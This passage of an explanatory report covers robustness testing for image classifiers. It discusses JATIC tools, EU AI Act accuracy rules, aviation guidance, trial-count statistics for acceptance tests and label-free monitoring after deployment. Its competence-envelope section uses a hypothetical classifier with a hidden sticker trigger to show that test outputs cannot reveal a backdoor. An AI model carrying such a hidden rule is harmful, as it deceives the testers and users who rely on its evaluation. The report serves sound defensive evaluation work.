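The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) divides testing into four overlapping areas: the model alone, the model within a larger system, its use by people, and its operation under realistic conditions. According to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), its software programme, JATIC, covers only model testing and began with image classification and object detection.

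One of the programme's tools, the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), simulates changes in the camera, such as a different focal length, a smaller aperture or stronger compression. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* explains that testers need simulation because collecting photographs under every condition is too expensive and sometimes impossible. The tester supplies a model, a labelled data set and one metric. The software then alters every image by a fixed amount, computes the metric, repeats this at each level and reports the results against a threshold. OpenTeams' *NRTK Tutorial* demonstrates this by gradually blurring drone photographs and testing a model that finds objects in them. It uses only a few images and an arbitrary threshold of 0.15, so other testers can reuse its procedure but not its results or threshold.

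HEART, which IBM built with the JATIC programme, measures the effect of deliberate attacks of increasing strength. Its *Evaluation Metrics* distinguishes three kinds of accuracy. The example in the table assumes that the attack doesn't turn any wrong answers into right ones.

| Measure | Images counted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | All images, before the attack | 90 of 100, or 90% |
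| Robust accuracy | All images, after the attack | 54 of 100, or 54% |
| Adversarial accuracy | Only images classified correctly before the attack | 54 of 90, or 60% |

Robust and adversarial accuracy differ for the same model and attack, so readers who compare test reports need to check which one each report uses. None of the classification measures named in HEART uses confidence. NRTK lets the tester choose the metric, so in principle it could plot calibration error or selective risk if someone writes the code for them.

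### European civil rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. This wording seems to allow a single accuracy figure for clean test data, but a table of accuracy by type and severity of shift would be far more useful to a buyer. Article 15 sets no numerical limit and prescribes no plot, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It also lists backup and fail-safe plans, which would include runtime assurance, as ways to achieve robustness.

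Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with those of machine-learning research. There is still some time to fill in the details, because an amendment postponed the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028.

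EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. Its existing guidance uses the operational design domain, the set of operating conditions for which a developer designs an AI component. A robustness curve can help set the limits of that domain, for example by showing how much haze a vision system tolerates. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about a whole system into requirements for its AI component. Safety cases in aviation also cover outliers. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, a report on neural networks in aircraft, covers out-of-distribution detection and runtime monitoring for a system that looks for other air traffic.

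### A worked acceptance test

Article 15 gives no number, so someone has to choose one. Suppose the user requires an error rate below 5%, and a tester has to pick between two versions of the cat, chicken and dog classifier for an outdoor camera. The table gives each version's true error rate in fog.

| Fog level | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.5% |
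| 3 | 9% | 4% |
| 4 | 22% | 7% |
| 5 | 45% | 15% |

The curves cross between levels 1 and 2. Model A meets the limit up to level 2 and model B up to level 3, so B is the better choice under the Lincoln Laboratory rule. But if fog at the site never exceeds level 2, A is the better choice. With 80% of photographs at level 0, 15% at level 1 and 5% at level 2, A's error rate is 1.3% and B's is 2.6%. If the tester can't rule out thicker fog, B is safer, because A makes more than twice as many errors at level 3.

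Neither model is acceptable at levels 4 and 5, so the tester could approve B for fog up to level 3 and require a person to take over above that. This restriction works only if someone can tell level 3 from level 4 on site, for example with a visibility sensor.

A real tester doesn't know the true error rates, and a low measured one may be luck. If the true error rate is 5% or more, the chance of seeing no mistakes in $n$ independent trials is at most $0.95^n$. This first falls below 5% at 59 trials:

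$$0.95^{59}\approx 0.048$$

If a classifier makes no mistakes in 59 trials, its error rate is below 5% at the 95% statistical confidence level. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types of shift at five levels each, which makes 80 test points. Running 59 trials at each point would take 4,720 trials.

Those 4,720 trials are the minimum, and almost any model would fail a test that allows no mistakes. A model with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a mistake, and practically no chance of doing so at all 80 points. Allowing some mistakes in a longer test gives the same 95% guarantee at each point but makes it much easier for a good model to pass.

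| Mistakes allowed per point | Trials per point | Trials for 80 points | Chance that a model with 1% error passes one point | Chance that it passes all 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 4,720 | 55% | Almost zero |
| 1 | 93 | 7,440 | 76% | Almost zero |
| 4 | 181 | 14,480 | 96% | 5% |
| 10 | 336 | 26,880 | 99.9% | 95% |

The last column assumes separate photographs at each point. With simulated damage, a tester can alter the same photographs in 80 ways, so even the last row would require only 336 labelled photographs. The result at each point is still valid, but if those photographs are unusually easy, all 80 results will be too good. Testing in real fog requires new photographs for every fog level. These must also be independent of one another, so 59 consecutive video frames of the same dog can't be used as 59 separate photographs.

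Showing that a model meets the limit takes far more data when its true error rate is close to the limit. Model B has a true error rate of 4% at fog level 3, so it would pass the 59-trial test there only 9% of the time. The tester would need roughly 2,700 photographs at that level for an 80% chance of showing that the error rate is below 5%. Testers can therefore often demonstrate only part of the range in which a model meets the limit.

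Testing more points also makes it more likely that an unacceptable condition passes by chance. If 20 conditions each had an error rate of exactly 5%, about one would pass by chance. A tester can reduce this risk by testing each type of shift from mild to severe and stopping at the first failure. The approved range for a type can then be too wide only if the first unacceptable level passes by chance, and the probability of that is at most 5%. Keeping the probability that any of the 16 types gets too wide a range below 5% requires 113 trials without a mistake at each point, instead of 59.

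### Stresses that occur together

Fog may come with a shaking camera or a dirty lens, and separate curves for fog and blur don't show their combined effect. Suppose model B has these error rates when both are present:

| | Fog 0 | Fog 1 | Fog 2 | Fog 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blur 0** | 2.5% | 3% | 3.5% | 4% |
| **Blur 1** | 3% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| **Blur 2** | 4% | 6% | 12% | 22% |
| **Blur 3** | 4.5% | 9% | 20% | 38% |

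The top row and left column show the separate curves for fog and blur, and every error rate in them is below 5%. A tester who had only those curves would approve both fog and blur up to level 3, but only 8 of the 16 combinations meet the limit.

Testing shifts in combination quickly increases the number of trials. OpenTeams warns that in NRTK, three settings with five values each require 125 passes over the whole data set. Sixteen types of shift form 120 pairs, each with 25 combinations of levels, so running 59 trials per combination would take 177,000 trials. The tester therefore has to choose the combinations that are likely to occur in use, such as fog with darkness.

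Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, propose describing acceptable conditions as a single region, the competence envelope, instead of setting a separate limit for each stress. Its four axes are data drift, data scarcity, deliberate contamination and shortage of computing resources. A condition lies inside the envelope if the model's predictions and explanations both reach a set minimum score. The prediction score, $C$, measures reliability, and the explanation score, $F$, measures how closely the influence of each input feature on the answer matches a reference profile. If $C$ and $F$ never rise as stress increases, a tester can increase several stresses together and stop at the first level where either score is too low. All milder levels of the same mixture are then acceptable. That assumption can fail. For example,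 a car rotated by 180° may be easier to recognise than one rotated by 90°.

The envelope includes explanations because test results can't reveal how a model responds to a feature absent from the test data. Suppose two animal classifiers are identical except that one labels any photograph showing a yellow sticker "dog". If no test photograph shows a sticker, the two give the same answers with the same confidence, so their accuracy, calibration and AUROC are equal. Their answers differ only once stickers appear in use. Shakhovska and colleagues prove that no measure based only on test inputs, labels and predictions can distinguish two such models better than chance, so the tester has to examine how the model works inside.

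The theorem assumes a fixed test distribution, so it is less of a problem for robustness curves. A tester who adds stickers to the photographs changes that distribution and will see the fault at once. The curves can't show the effect of a change that nobody thought to test. An internal check such as $F$ might help in that case, but it requires a trustworthy reference profile. If the tester takes the reference from the classifier with the sticker rule, that classifier will match it perfectly.

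In experiments by Shakhovska and colleagues, the prediction measure failed under drift, while the explanation measure failed under data scarcity and model compression. These results support measuring both, at least where people rely on the explanations. If nobody sees the explanations, a fall in $F$ alone is a reason to investigate but not necessarily to withdraw the model.

### Estimating accuracy in use without labels

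A deployed system's inputs usually have no labels, so evaluators cannot calculate its accuracy directly. They may still be able to estimate its position on a curve plotted in earlier tests.

1. During testing, record accuracy at each severity level together with some quantity that needs no labels. This could be brightness, distance from the training data or the KS(conf) distance between two sets of confidence scores.
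2. In use, compute the same quantity for each new batch.
3. Read the accuracy off the test results, interpolating where necessary.

For example, suppose model B had an accuracy of 96% at fog level 3, where the KS distance was 0.10, and 93% at level 4, where the distance was 0.20. If a new batch had a distance of 0.15, we would estimate the model's accuracy on it at about 94.5%. That is just below the required 95%, so a person should take over.

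The Defense Department's tools cover part of this procedure. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* describes a tool that looks for statistical differences between operational and training data. Its underlying software, DataEval, can also log measures of drift after deployment. A difference between data sets can be used to estimate accuracy only after someone has matched differences of that size to measured accuracy.

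How much confidence falls for a given loss of accuracy depends on the type of shift. In experiments by Su and colleagues, new subtypes lowered ResNet-50's confidence only 57% as much as corruption that caused the same loss of accuracy. If a monitor assumed that accuracy loss is proportional to confidence loss and was fitted to the corrupted images, it would therefore estimate only 57% of the accuracy loss on new subtypes. Mean confidence is no better as a direct estimate of accuracy, because it usually falls more slowly than accuracy.

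A classifier can lose accuracy even when its inputs stay the same. If criminals copy a bank's genuine emails word for word, a spam filter that reads only the text receives the same inputs as before, but the correct labels have changed. No method that uses only those inputs can detect the change.

Shakhovska and colleagues tested a label-free monitor on several years of texts about climate. Its signal had a rank correlation of 0.90 with errors up to six years later. This is encouraging, although the correlation would also be high if the signal and the errors both simply rose over time. Using the monitor to decide which inputs the model should decline reduced errors by 28%, but the usefulness of that reduction depends on how many inputs the model declined.

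The Department of Defense recommends monitoring performance continuously after deployment and setting thresholds at which someone intervenes. A label-free estimate can give an early warning, but a small random sample of labelled inputs is a more dependable check. Suppose someone labels 59 random inputs each month and investigates if the model got three or more wrong. A model with a 1% error rate would trigger a false alarm in about 2% of months. If its error rate rose to 10%, the check would have a 94% chance of detecting the increase in the first month, whatever the cause.
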